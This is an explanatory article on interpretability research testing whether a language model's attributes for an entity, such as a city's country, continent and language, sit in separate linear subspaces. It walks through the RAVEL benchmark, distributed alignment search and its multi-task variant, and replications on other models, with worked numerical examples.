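# Whether the attributes of one entity occupy separate linear subspaces in a language model's residual stream

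## What an attribute subspace is, and four meanings of "separate"

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A good one continues "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Both answers depend on a vector, a long list of numbers, that the network computes when it processes the name "Paris". Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks, called interpretability researchers, want to know how one such vector can hold many facts about one thing. A common proposal is that each attribute of the thing, such as its continent, language or time zone, has its own small part of the vector space. If so, researchers could measure or edit one attribute by itself, for example by correcting a city's time zone inside the model without changing its language.

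The proposal is hard to test, partly because "to itself" can mean several different things.

### The vector at the end of a name

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea can become the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts with its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Much of the work on attributes uses Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

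A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between all layers. A layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding its result back in. What one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, so layers can keep different information apart by writing it in different subspaces. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so it needs only a small share of the stream's dimensions.

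Every token has its own residual stream, so a researcher has to choose which one to study. The usual choice is the last token of the entity's name because, in these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. It converted the vector at each position into its 50 highest-scoring tokens, then counted how many of those occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. At the last name token, the share rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the other positions. For "Joe Montana", the tokens from GPT-J's vector included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied the process in more detail for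 1,500 athletes in the model Pythia 2.8B. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the name on its final token, and a few early feed-forward layers then turn the name into a vector from which a linear readout gives the athlete's sport.

This is a convenient place to look, but not the only possible one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the last token in *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether attributes can be separated, but they warn that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need several layers, often not adjacent ones, to work out a typical fact about an entity, and that for most facts a different set of layers could also work. So a subspace at layer 16 shows where an attribute is represented at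 that layer, but not where the model stores the fact.

### Directions, subspaces, projections and probes

A direction is a line through zero in the space of possible vectors. A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. Two directions give a plane, three give a three-dimensional space, and so on up to 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the point in the subspace nearest to it. The remainder, which is the vector minus that point, is at right angles to the subspace.

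For example, to project the vector (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, we first multiply matching entries and add, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). An edit keeps the remainder and replaces the coefficient 2. If another entity has coefficient 5 along the same direction, the edited vector is (0.8, −0.6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4).

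A small subspace can hold a lot of information. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions to 20 and measured how well mentions of the same entity still clustered together. The score was 0.90 out of 1, 3% below the score with all 4,096 dimensions.

A linear probe reads an attribute's value from an activation vector, using one weight for each number in the vector. A researcher fits the weights on examples where the value is known, then reads the value for a new entity by multiplying each number in its vector by the matching weight and adding the products. For an attribute such as continent, each continent has its own set of weights, and the probe picks the continent with the highest total. The weights form the probe vector, which can point in a different direction from the representation vector, the vector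 the model adds to the activations as the attribute's value rises. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats the two as separate objects.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all features and the weak version only some. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found relations between word vectors such as king − queen ≈ man − woman. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strong version already has counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because any feature that fails a test can be counted as an exception. The survey proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature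 and one dataset at a time, and it makes sense to treat attributes the same way. The weekday circle is less of a problem for attribute subspaces, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a subspace, but it does show that a single direction may not be enough.

Even where the hypothesis holds for every attribute of a city, it leaves open how the subspaces lie relative to one another.

### Four things "separate" can mean

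- **Decodable.** A probe can recover each attribute from the vector.
- **Meeting only at zero.** No vector except zero lies in both attributes' subspaces.
- **Orthogonal.** Every direction in one subspace is at a right angle to every direction in the other. In terms of cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each such pair scores 0.
- **Isolated under a swap.** Replace the part of the vector in one attribute's subspace with the same part from another entity (an interchange intervention), and the model's answers about the other attributes stay as they were.

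Decodability is the weakest of these meanings. It establishes only that the information is present, and Lee and colleagues stress that this is different from the model using the information to produce an answer. It also doesn't identify a unique subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender and profession in the vectors that BERT, an older text model, computes for short biographies. Two standard methods each found a gender subspace from which a probe could read gender as well as from the full vector. One method left very little gender information outside its subspace, but the other left a lot. The vector evidently encodes gender more than once, so it is risky to speak of *the* gender subspace or to measure its orientation relative to the profession subspace.

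Meeting only at zero is a weak geometric condition. Two randomly chosen 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space will almost always satisfy it. The condition also applies only to pairs of subspaces, so it can mislead when there are more than two attributes. For example, the lines through the origin in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet pairwise only at zero, but they all lie in one plane, and a point in a plane cannot record three values that vary freely.

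Orthogonal subspaces meet only at zero, because a vector in both would be orthogonal to itself, and only the zero vector is. But two subspaces can meet only at zero without being orthogonal. Suppose a model writes a city's age along (1, 0) and its size along (1, 1). These two lines meet only at zero, but the angle between them is 45 degrees. A city with age 2 and size 1 gets the vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1), and one with age 5 and size 4 gets (9, 4).

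Reading causes no trouble here. The probe vector (1, −1) returns the ages, 2 and 5, and the probe vector (0, 1) returns the sizes, 1 and 4. Swapping is another matter. Suppose a researcher wants to give the first city the second one's age:

| Edit to the first city | New vector | Age (should be 5) | Size (should be 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the component along the representation vector (1, 0) | (9, 1) | 8 | 1 |
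| Swap the component along the probe vector (1, −1) | (4.5, −0.5) | 5 | −0.5 |
| Read the age with (1, −1), then add the difference along (1, 0) | (6, 1) | 5 | 1 |

A swap along the representation vector overshoots, because the second city's component includes some of its size. A swap along the probe vector gives the right age but the wrong size. Only an edit that uses both vectors succeeds. If the model had written size along (0, 1), at a right angle to age, each attribute's probe vector and representation vector would have coincided, and the plain swap would have worked. Orthogonality is useful in practice because it makes this simple edit possible. Linear reading can work even when the representation vectors are far from orthogonal to one another. Garg and colleagues show that it needs each attribute's probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* attributes' representation vectors.

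There are two further reasons not to treat orthogonality as the natural definition. First, a 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a model may well represent more features than that. Second, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible linear change of coordinates can alter the angles between subspaces but not whether they meet only at zero. A claim about angles therefore assumes more about the space than a claim about overlap does.

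None of these geometric properties determines how swapping an attribute affects the model's answers. Suppose age lies along (1, 0) and size along the orthogonal direction (0, 1), and a later layer answers questions about size from the sum of the two coordinates. A city at (2, 1) gives a sum of 3. Replacing its age coordinate with another city's moves it to (5, 1) and raises the sum to 6, so the answer about size changes even though the size coordinate is still 1.

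People often assume that attributes with orthogonal directions can be changed independently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists orthogonality among the ideas behind the linear representation hypothesis, "so changing one leaves the others untouched", but adds that it is rarely perfect in practice. Even perfect orthogonality would not be enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which two directions linked to a model's refusals were forced to be orthogonal. Removing either one from the activations still weakened the other in later layers. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with sentence properties such as tense and sentiment, where steering a feature tied to one property often changed several.

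Orthogonality helps somewhat. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) proves that nearly orthogonal features limit the side effects of an intervention, provided the activations are a sum of a few active features. Orthogonality removes one source of side effects, the overlap between directions. Only swapping an attribute and checking the model's answers can show whether later layers combine what they read.

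### Two reasons why attributes move together

If a swap aimed at one attribute also changes another, one has to consider how the attributes are related in the world before attributing the change to their subspaces.

Sometimes one attribute determines another. Country determines continent, apart from a few countries such as Turkey that lie on two, but continent does not determine country. Suppose one probe readout gives 1 for French cities and 0 for all others, another does the same for Spanish cities, and so on. The sum of the readouts for all European countries is then a readout for Europe, so a subspace that yields the country in this way also yields the continent, however the model is built. Inference from one attribute to another can also affect the result of a swap. If we replace France with Japan in the vector for Paris and leave everything else alone, the vector describes a city that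 is in Japan and in Europe. A model that looks up the continent directly will still output "Europe", but one that works out the continent from the country will output "Asia", even if the two subspaces are orthogonal. The changed output may be a sound inference from the new country, so it does not prove that the model stores the two attributes together.

Other attributes are only correlated. A birth year does not determine a death year, but few people live past a hundred, so across history the two rise together. The strength of the correlation depends on the sample. If birth year has a standard deviation of 200 years, age at death has a standard deviation of 20 years, and the two are independent, then the correlation between birth year and death year is about 0.995. Among people born within a single decade, it falls to about 0.14. A probe fitted on the wide sample can score very well on birth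 year while relying mostly on death year.

Correlation also undermines the obvious test of an attribute's subspace, which is to remove it and see whether a probe can still find the attribute. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One axis encodes grammatical number and an orthogonal axis encodes the verb. Even if we erase the number axis completely, a probe can still infer the number from the verb, so the correct subspace fails the test.

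An experimenter studying a correlation can look for people who break the pattern, or sample so that it weakens, but an entailment has no exceptions to find. Neither kind of relation in the world determines how the attributes are related in the model. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes dependence in the data from dependence between directions in the model's computation, and notes that a model may process related features independently. Two directions may also influence each other while another mechanism in the model offsets the effect during normal operation.

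## Six attributes of a city in Llama-2-7B

RAVEL tests the last of these meanings, isolation under a swap. Huang and colleagues applied it to five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes, listed for Paris as continent (Europe), country (France), language (French), latitude (49), longitude (2) and time zone (Europe/Paris). The aim is to find six subspaces in Llama-2-7B, one per attribute, such that swapping any one changes its attribute and leaves the other five unchanged.

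### Cities, prompts and splits

The full dataset has 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates, which are short texts with a gap for the city's name. Some templates are sentences, such as "… is a city in the country of". Others imitate a data file that breaks off just before the value, and many begin with a worked example for another city. The attributes differ greatly in how many values they take, with 6 continents but 158 countries, 159 languages and 267 time zones.

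If Llama-2-7B already gets an attribute of a city wrong, such as its country, a wrong answer after the swap is no evidence about subspaces. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate, so the results below apply to cities whose attributes the model usually gives correctly. On these cities and templates, it gives the right value 97.1% of the time, counting a latitude or longitude as right if it is within 2 of the true value.

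The experimenters held back test data in two ways. The entity split tests whether a subspace found on some cities works for others. It uses half of the cities for training, a quarter for choosing settings such as the size of the subspace, and a quarter for the final test, all with the same templates. The context split tests whether the subspace still works when the question is worded differently, so it divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the cities the same.

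The entity split matters because a linear probe can memorise a few hundred names in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Linear probes fitted at layer 7 predicted all six attributes with 100% accuracy for cities in their training data. For new cities, accuracy was 96% for continent, 78% for country, 60% for language and 13% for longitude.

### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

Each test uses two texts, a base and a source. The base is a prompt about one attribute of a city, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source mentions another city, for example "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter runs the model on the source and records the vector at the last token of "Tokyo" at a chosen layer. Then the experimenter runs the model on the base, replaces part of the vector at "Paris" with the same part of the Tokyo vector, and lets the remaining layers run.

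Swapping the continent subspace must change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia". It must also leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as "French" rather than changing it to "Japanese".

The source text doesn't have to mention the attribute. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the base is a prompt about Tokyo's country and the source is a fragment of Wikipedia text, "in what is now southern Vancouver". After a country swap, the answer should be "Canada", a word that appears in neither text. For the swap to work, the model must have inferred the country by the time it has read "Vancouver".

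In symbols, let *h* be the vector for the base city and *h′* the vector for the source city. Let W be a matrix with *k* rows, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The rows span the subspace, and multiplying a vector by WᵀW projects it onto that subspace. The swapped vector is

new *h* = (I − WᵀW)*h* + WᵀW*h′*

The first term is the remainder of Paris, and the second is Tokyo's projection. With *k* = 1 and W = (0.6, 0.8), this edit turned (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4) above. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, write the same operation as *h* + Wᵀ(W*h′* − W*h*), which shows more clearly that the edit replaces only *k* coefficients, the entries of W*h*.

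### How DAS finds the subspace

Choosing W is hard because an attribute need not line up with any individual entry of the vector, so picking out entries may not work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8.

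| Step | Hidden numbers | Sum | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, inputs (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Source, inputs (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's first hidden number | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base rotated back, first coordinate swapped, rotated again | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

The swap is meant to change the first input from 0 to 1, so the output should become "true". Replacing the first hidden number fails. If we first undo the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and the swap succeeds. The network has a separate direction for each input, but neither direction lines up with a single hidden number.

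In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues search for it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with random directions, performs swaps, and adjusts the directions step by step so that the desired answer becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. For an attribute A, the search minimises the average over many pairs of

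L_Cause(A) = −log P(source city's value of A), computed after the swap on a prompt about A

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is 0.69 when the model gives the desired answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. For speed, Huang and colleagues compute only the *k* rows of W that they need instead of a full rotation of all 4,096 dimensions. With *k* = 512, those rows still contain about two million adjustable numbers, enough that the search might create an effect instead of finding one.

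L_Cause does not penalize W for carrying other attributes along. Swapping in the entire Tokyo vector would satisfy L_Cause, but it would also change the country, the language and every other attribute.

Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, closes this gap with a second kind of term. For each other attribute A*, it adds

L_Iso(A*) = −log P(base city's value of A*), computed after the same swap on a prompt about A*

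and the total loss for a city attribute is

L_MDAS(A) = L_Cause(A) + ⅕ × (sum of L_Iso(A*) over the five other attributes)

So an intervention on the continent subspace must make the model place Paris in Asia while it still gives the country as France, the language as French, the latitude as 49, the longitude as 2 and the time zone as Europe/Paris. The last requirement is slightly odd, because the time zone's name includes "Europe".

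### Three scores, and what a swap that does nothing would get

On the test data, Huang and colleagues count answers:

- **Cause(A)** is the share of swaps, on prompts about A, after which the model gives the source city's value.
- **Iso(A)** is the share of swaps, on prompts about another attribute, after which the model still gives the base city's value. They compute this share for each of the other attributes and take the average.
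- **Disentangle(A)** = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A)).

Iso is an average over five attributes, so it can be high even when two attributes are not separated. If swapping the country always changed the language but no other attribute, Iso would still be 80 out of 100. This matters because country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate, along with latitude and longitude.

The Disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Iso, is about 50 when there is no separation at all. If a swap changes nothing, for example because every row of W points in a direction that the later layers ignore, the model's answers stay the same. Iso is then nearly 100 (about 97 for cities, since the model makes some mistakes anyway), and Cause is 0 as long as the two cities have different values. An ideal swap of the whole vector also scores 50, with a Cause of 100 and an Iso of 0.

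The reference point rises when many pairs share a value, because leaving the answer alone then counts as a success on Cause. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran the country and continent test on all 1,600 ordered pairs of 40 cities. They used a search to select which individual entries of the layer 1 vector to swap. For the continent, the search selected 12% of the entries, and the model then gave the desired continent 48% of the time and the desired country 97% of the time, an average of 72%. For the country, it selected 89% of the entries, and the model gave the desired continent 46% of the time and the desired country 96% of the time, an average of 71%. Swapping almost nothing and almost everything, respectively, would produce these results if slightly under half of the pairs share a continent.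 Chaudhary and Geiger sensibly plot the score of an empty swap next to their results.

In the Llama-2-7B test, shared values seem to matter much less. One of the weaker methods has a Cause score of only 5.0 for language, which would be hard to get if many pairs of cities spoke the same one. So 50 is a reasonable reference for the overall results on unseen entities, which average over all five entity types:

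| What the experimenters swap | Disentangle | Difference from 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole vector | 40.5 | −9.5 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained without labels | 48.6 | −1.4 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | +6.5 |
| An MDAS subspace | 60.1 | +10.1 |

A swap that does nothing scores 50, and only the two rotation methods in the table beat it. MDAS covers about a fifth of the distance from 50 to a perfect score. If the baseline were 0, the table would suggest that every method separates attributes to some degree and that MDAS is moderately better than the rest. The full swap scores below 50 because it often fails even to transfer the new value. Its Disentangle score of 40.5 means that Cause and Iso add up to 81, so Cause can't be higher than 81.

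*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, addresses the problem by using test prompts of which half are about the targeted attribute and half are not. It reports that swapping the full vector fails completely.

The averages also conceal large differences between entity types. For verbs, MDAS scores 49.5 on unseen entities, with an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8. Its subspaces leave the other attributes unchanged mainly because they have very little effect. For the past tense, DAS comes close to a full swap, with a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9, while MDAS comes close to no swap, with a Cause of 1.2 and an Iso of 88.4. It's hard to see how either method could have done much better, because the past tense "wrote" identifies the verb "write", and with it the verb's meaning and pronunciation, so there is little left to vary independently.

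Cities are the most favourable case. There MDAS scores 73.4 on unseen entities, more than 12 points above any other entity type.

### Country, continent and language

Each cell of the next table gives Cause first and Iso second.

| Attribute | DAS, unseen cities | MDAS, unseen cities | DAS, unseen prompts | MDAS, unseen prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 | 89.3 / 17.7 | 70.7 / 70.5 |
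| Continent | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 | 84.9 / 58.9 | 64.9 / 86.6 |
| Language | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 | 54.0 / 27.7 | 20.0 / 90.3 |
| Average of all six | 73.0 / 51.3 | 57.1 / 89.8 | 75.3 / 40.6 | 55.4 / 85.9 |

On unseen cities, adding the isolation term raises the average Iso from 51.3 to 89.8 and lowers the average Cause from 73.0 to 57.1. Iso rises by much more than Cause falls, which is the main evidence that the model's city attributes can be separated to a considerable degree. If the attributes were completely mixed, every gain in Iso would lower Cause by the same amount, and the Disentangle score would stay near 50.

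However, after a swap of an MDAS subspace, the model gives the new value only slightly more than half of the time. Part of the subspace that DAS used to change an attribute was evidently also used for other attributes, so MDAS had to exclude it.

**Country** gains the most from the extra term among these three attributes. Swapping the DAS subspace for country comes close to swapping the whole city, and the model keeps its other answers in less than a third of cases. DAS is not trained to exclude other attributes, so this low figure does not prove that country is entangled with them. Swapping the MDAS subspace changes the country in about two thirds of cases and preserves more than four fifths of the other answers.

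**Continent** separates best, with a Disentangle score of about 81, but swapping its DAS subspace still changed the time zone to the source city's in 62% of swaps. The labels may explain part of this. Most time zone labels begin with the name of the continent, so a model that has switched to "Asia" is counted as having changed the city's time zone if it just repeats that word.

**Language** is the weak case. Its Cause score is 51.7 on unseen cities but only 20.0 on unseen prompts. The Iso score on unseen prompts is 90.3, so the average there is about 55, only slightly better than making no intervention. DAS reached a Cause score of 54.0 on the same prompts, so interventions could change the language under new wordings, but the subspace found with the isolation term did so much less often.

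The cities in this split were all in the training data, so the wording must be responsible. Text after the city's name cannot change the vector at the name, so either the new text before the name changed it, or the later layers used information from outside the subspace for the reworded questions. In both cases, MDAS found something less general than "the language of the city".

A Cause score in the middle of the range, such as the average of 65.6 for country, is also ambiguous. The subspace might carry the attribute imperfectly for every city, or it might carry something simpler that agrees with the attribute only for some cities. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a clear example of the second case in a small GPT-2 model trained to evaluate the formula "(a and b) or c". A DAS subspace that was supposed to carry the result passed about 78% of its swap tests,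 but it worked well mainly on inputs where "a and b" was false. The result on those inputs is c, so a subspace that tracks only c would look like a subspace for the whole formula.

In the same experiments, the directions most useful to a probe for identifying a city's continent were mostly not the ones the model used to answer. Besides DAS, Huang and colleagues tested a subspace found by adversarial probing, which looks for the directions whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to recover the attribute. Swapping that subspace gave the new continent in only 21.0% of cases on unseen cities, compared with 69.2% for MDAS, even though a linear probe could identify the continent of an unseen city with 96% accuracy as early as layer 7.

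### Separation across the layers

The city scores above come from layer 16, halfway through the model. Huang and colleagues also ran MDAS for country at other layers. In the early layers, the subspaces they found failed on unseen cities, so Cause was low. From layer 8 onwards Cause was relatively high, but Iso was at first only about 0.5, so a country swap disturbed about half of the answers about other attributes. Iso had risen to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

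An early vector may mostly encode which name the model has just processed. A subspace could then be fitted to the training cities but would not generalize to new ones. This fits the earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that facts about an entity accumulate at its last token over the layers. RAVEL adds that attributes become readable well before they become separable. At layer 7 a probe can already identify a new city's continent almost every time, but at layer 8 swapping the country still disrupts many of the answers about other attributes.

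The rise in Iso could instead have occurred because the later tokens of the prompt had already copied the continent from the "Paris" position by layer 16. Changing the vector at "Paris" would then come too late to affect the answer about the continent, and Iso would go up even if the two attributes were as mixed as before. Chaudhary and Geiger give a similar explanation for GPT-2 small, where DAS gets worse after layer 7. They suggest that the model is moving information about the city away from the city's token.

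The scores for the other attributes limit how much this can explain in Llama-2-7B. At layer 16, each attribute's own MDAS subspace still has a Cause score between 46.0 and 69.2, so in about half the cases or more, depending on the attribute, the model had not finished reading the information from the name. Some of the increase in Iso may come from answers that were already settled. Reporting Cause for all six attributes at every layer, next to the Iso curve for country, would show how much.

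### Separate searches, separate rotations

Each attribute has its own search and its own W, so the experiment does not show that the six MDAS subspaces are perpendicular to one another. The rows of the country matrix are perpendicular to one another, but the loss does not constrain the angle between a row of the country matrix and a row of the continent matrix.

Two subspaces can both pass every test and still overlap. In a space with three axes, for example, the model might encode country along the first and continent along the second, while later layers don't use the third. The plane through the first and third axes is then a perfect country subspace, because swapping it changes only the country. The plane through the second and third axes is a perfect continent subspace for the same reason. The two planes share the third axis, so they are neither orthogonal nor linearly independent.

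One-word answers can also hide small changes in the vector. If a country swap moves the vector slightly towards Asia, the model still answers "Europe" as long as that remains the most probable word. Two subspaces that are not quite orthogonal can therefore have high Iso scores.

The original version of DAS can provide evidence about orthogonality. Geiger and colleagues define swaps in which a single rotation serves several variables at once, with a different group of rotated dimensions for each, and these groups are orthogonal by construction. If one rotation of the city vector gave high Cause and Iso scores for all six attributes, it would show that mutually orthogonal subspaces can be used to change each attribute while largely preserving the others. Six separate searches show only that each attribute has some subspace that achieves the measured scores.

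This matters because of the subspaces' sizes. In their main text, Huang and colleagues emphasise that MDAS gets high scores with subspaces of about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160 out of 4,096. In the appendix, they report trying 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and keeping the size with the best Disentangle score on the tuning data. They found that for most attributes a larger size, such as 512 or 2,048, did better. Both statements can be true if a small subspace does well and a large one does somewhat better. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

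But a 160-dimensional subspace takes up only about 4% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, while a 2,048-dimensional one takes up half, and six subspaces of that size cannot all be orthogonal. A large subspace may also contain many directions that have no effect, like the third axis in the example, so the best-scoring size is a poor estimate of how many dimensions an attribute needs.

### Should Paris stay in Europe?

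When a swap moves Paris to Japan, RAVEL counts "Europe" as the correct answer about its continent. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders that includes RAVEL, gives a similar example of success, in which the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. One might object that the benchmark penalizes the model for applying correct geography, since a city in Japan can't be in Europe, though it could, unusually, be French-speaking.

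Choosing different pairs of cities doesn't avoid the problem. If both cities are on the same continent, such as Paris and Madrid, the test is uninformative because "Europe" is correct whether or not the continent moved with the country. If they are on different continents, success always requires a combination of country and continent that does not exist. Country and language are easier to test fairly, because replacing Paris's country with Zurich's while keeping its language describes a French-speaking city in Switzerland, and several exist.

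Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on its purpose. Anyone correcting a wrong country in a model would want the continent to be updated to match. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difference when comparing RAVEL with MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two knowledge-editing benchmarks that take such entailments into account. RAVEL has a different aim, which *MIB* makes explicit by drawing the hypothesis as a causal diagram. Country, continent and language are separate variables, with no arrow from country to continent, and the output is the value of whichever one the prompt is about. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still found DAS ahead of its own new method on this task. It applies the same rule that swapping an attribute the prompt is not about should change nothing.

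Requiring the continent to stay fixed is a reasonable test of that hypothesis, but success is more informative than failure. If the continent stays the same, the model must have obtained it from something the swap did not change. A continent that changes along with the country is ambiguous, because the model may have correctly inferred it from the new country.

For most prompts, Llama-2-7B still gives the city's original continent after its country is swapped. Under MDAS, the country subspace has an Iso of 82.7 across the five other attributes, and Huang and colleagues single out language, not continent, as hard to separate from country. This suggests that the model represents the continent independently of the swapped country.

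This conclusion may not hold if the model encodes the same attribute more than once, as Naowarat and colleagues found for gender in BERT. Llama-2-7B could store "France" in two places, using one copy to name the country and the other to infer the continent. The MDAS loss would then reward swapping the first copy and leaving the second unchanged. The model would answer "Japan" for the country and "Europe" for the continent, even though it still inferred the continent from the country.

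## Repeating the rotation test on other models, and checking the search itself

All the city scores above come from Llama-2-7B, and another model might separate a city's attributes less cleanly. The search also has millions of adjustable parameters, so it may have created the subspaces rather than found ones already in the model.

### Country, continent and language in two other models

*MIB* repeats part of the test on two open models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It covers three of the six attributes. Gemma answers 70.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama 66.5%, and the experimenters discard the prompts each model gets wrong. Half of the source texts are prompts about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the source city. Every subspace has one eighth as many dimensions as the residual stream, so each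 subspace in Llama has 512.

The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. It corresponds to the Disentangle score because the prompts are split evenly between the targeted attribute and the other two. The benchmark's rotation method is called DAS, but it is closer to MDAS because it is trained towards the predicted answer on both kinds of prompt.

At each layer, the experimenters try two positions, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keep the better one. These are the scores at the best layer:

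| Attribute and model | Whole vector | Selected entries of the vector | DAS subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent, Gemma | 62 | 71 | 85 |
| Continent, Llama | 62 | 80 | 83 |
| Country, Gemma | 57 | 65 | 67 |
| Country, Llama | 53 | 59 | 64 |
| Language, Gemma | 56 | 58 | 70 |
| Language, Llama | 57 | 64 | 70 |

The whole-vector column also gives a rough baseline. Changing the vector at the city's name after the last layer can't affect the answer, so the best whole-vector score should be at least as high as the score of a swap that does nothing. For continent, the best whole-vector score is well above 50%, probably because some pairs of cities share a continent. If a quarter of them do, a swap that does nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 62%.

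Compared with this baseline, DAS gains 21 to 23 points for continent, 13 or 14 for language, and 10 or 11 for country. The city result holds in both models, and continent again separates best. But country is the hardest attribute to separate, whereas in Llama-2-7B it was language. The smaller set of attributes may explain this. In the original test, a country swap had to preserve five attributes, including language, which is especially hard to separate from country. Here it has to preserve two, and language is still one of them.

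The results by layer show why swapping the whole vector fails. For country in Gemma, with prompts as source texts, DAS does well at layers 18 and 19, while the whole-vector swap does poorly at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. There, the vector reflects the question as well as the city. If the source prompt asks what people in Tokyo speak, a full swap can make the model answer "Japanese" when the base prompt asks for the country of Paris. DAS can swap the country without also swapping the question. However, DAS's success seems to occur at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so it is only weak evidence about the vector at the city's name.

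The Wikipedia sentences are a better test of the city's own vector, because they don't prompt the model for any attribute. With these sentences as sources, the whole-vector swap scores around 50 or lower at both positions. DAS improves from the early to the middle layers and shows a clear effect at the last token of the city's name, though its scores are generally lower than when the sources are prompts.

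### Letting a second network choose the subspace

Sun and colleagues ran the RAVEL test on Llama-3-8B and reported Cause and Iso separately. On cities, MDAS has a Cause score of 55.8 and an Iso score of 77.9, compared with 57.1 and 89.8 for unseen cities in Llama-2-7B. A swap transfers the new value about as often in both models, but the other answers stay the same less often in Llama-3-8B. Separation peaks about halfway through both models.

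Their own method, HyperDAS, does better, with a Cause score of 70.8 and an Iso score of 93.9. It trains a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the model's activations on the base and source texts. This network chooses which tokens to edit, where MDAS always uses the last token of the name. It also outputs a vector *v* that determines the subspace:

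R = R′(I − 2*vv*ᵀ / *v*ᵀ*v*)

All city attributes share R′, a matrix with 128 rows. The term in brackets is a reflection that reverses *v* and leaves every direction perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

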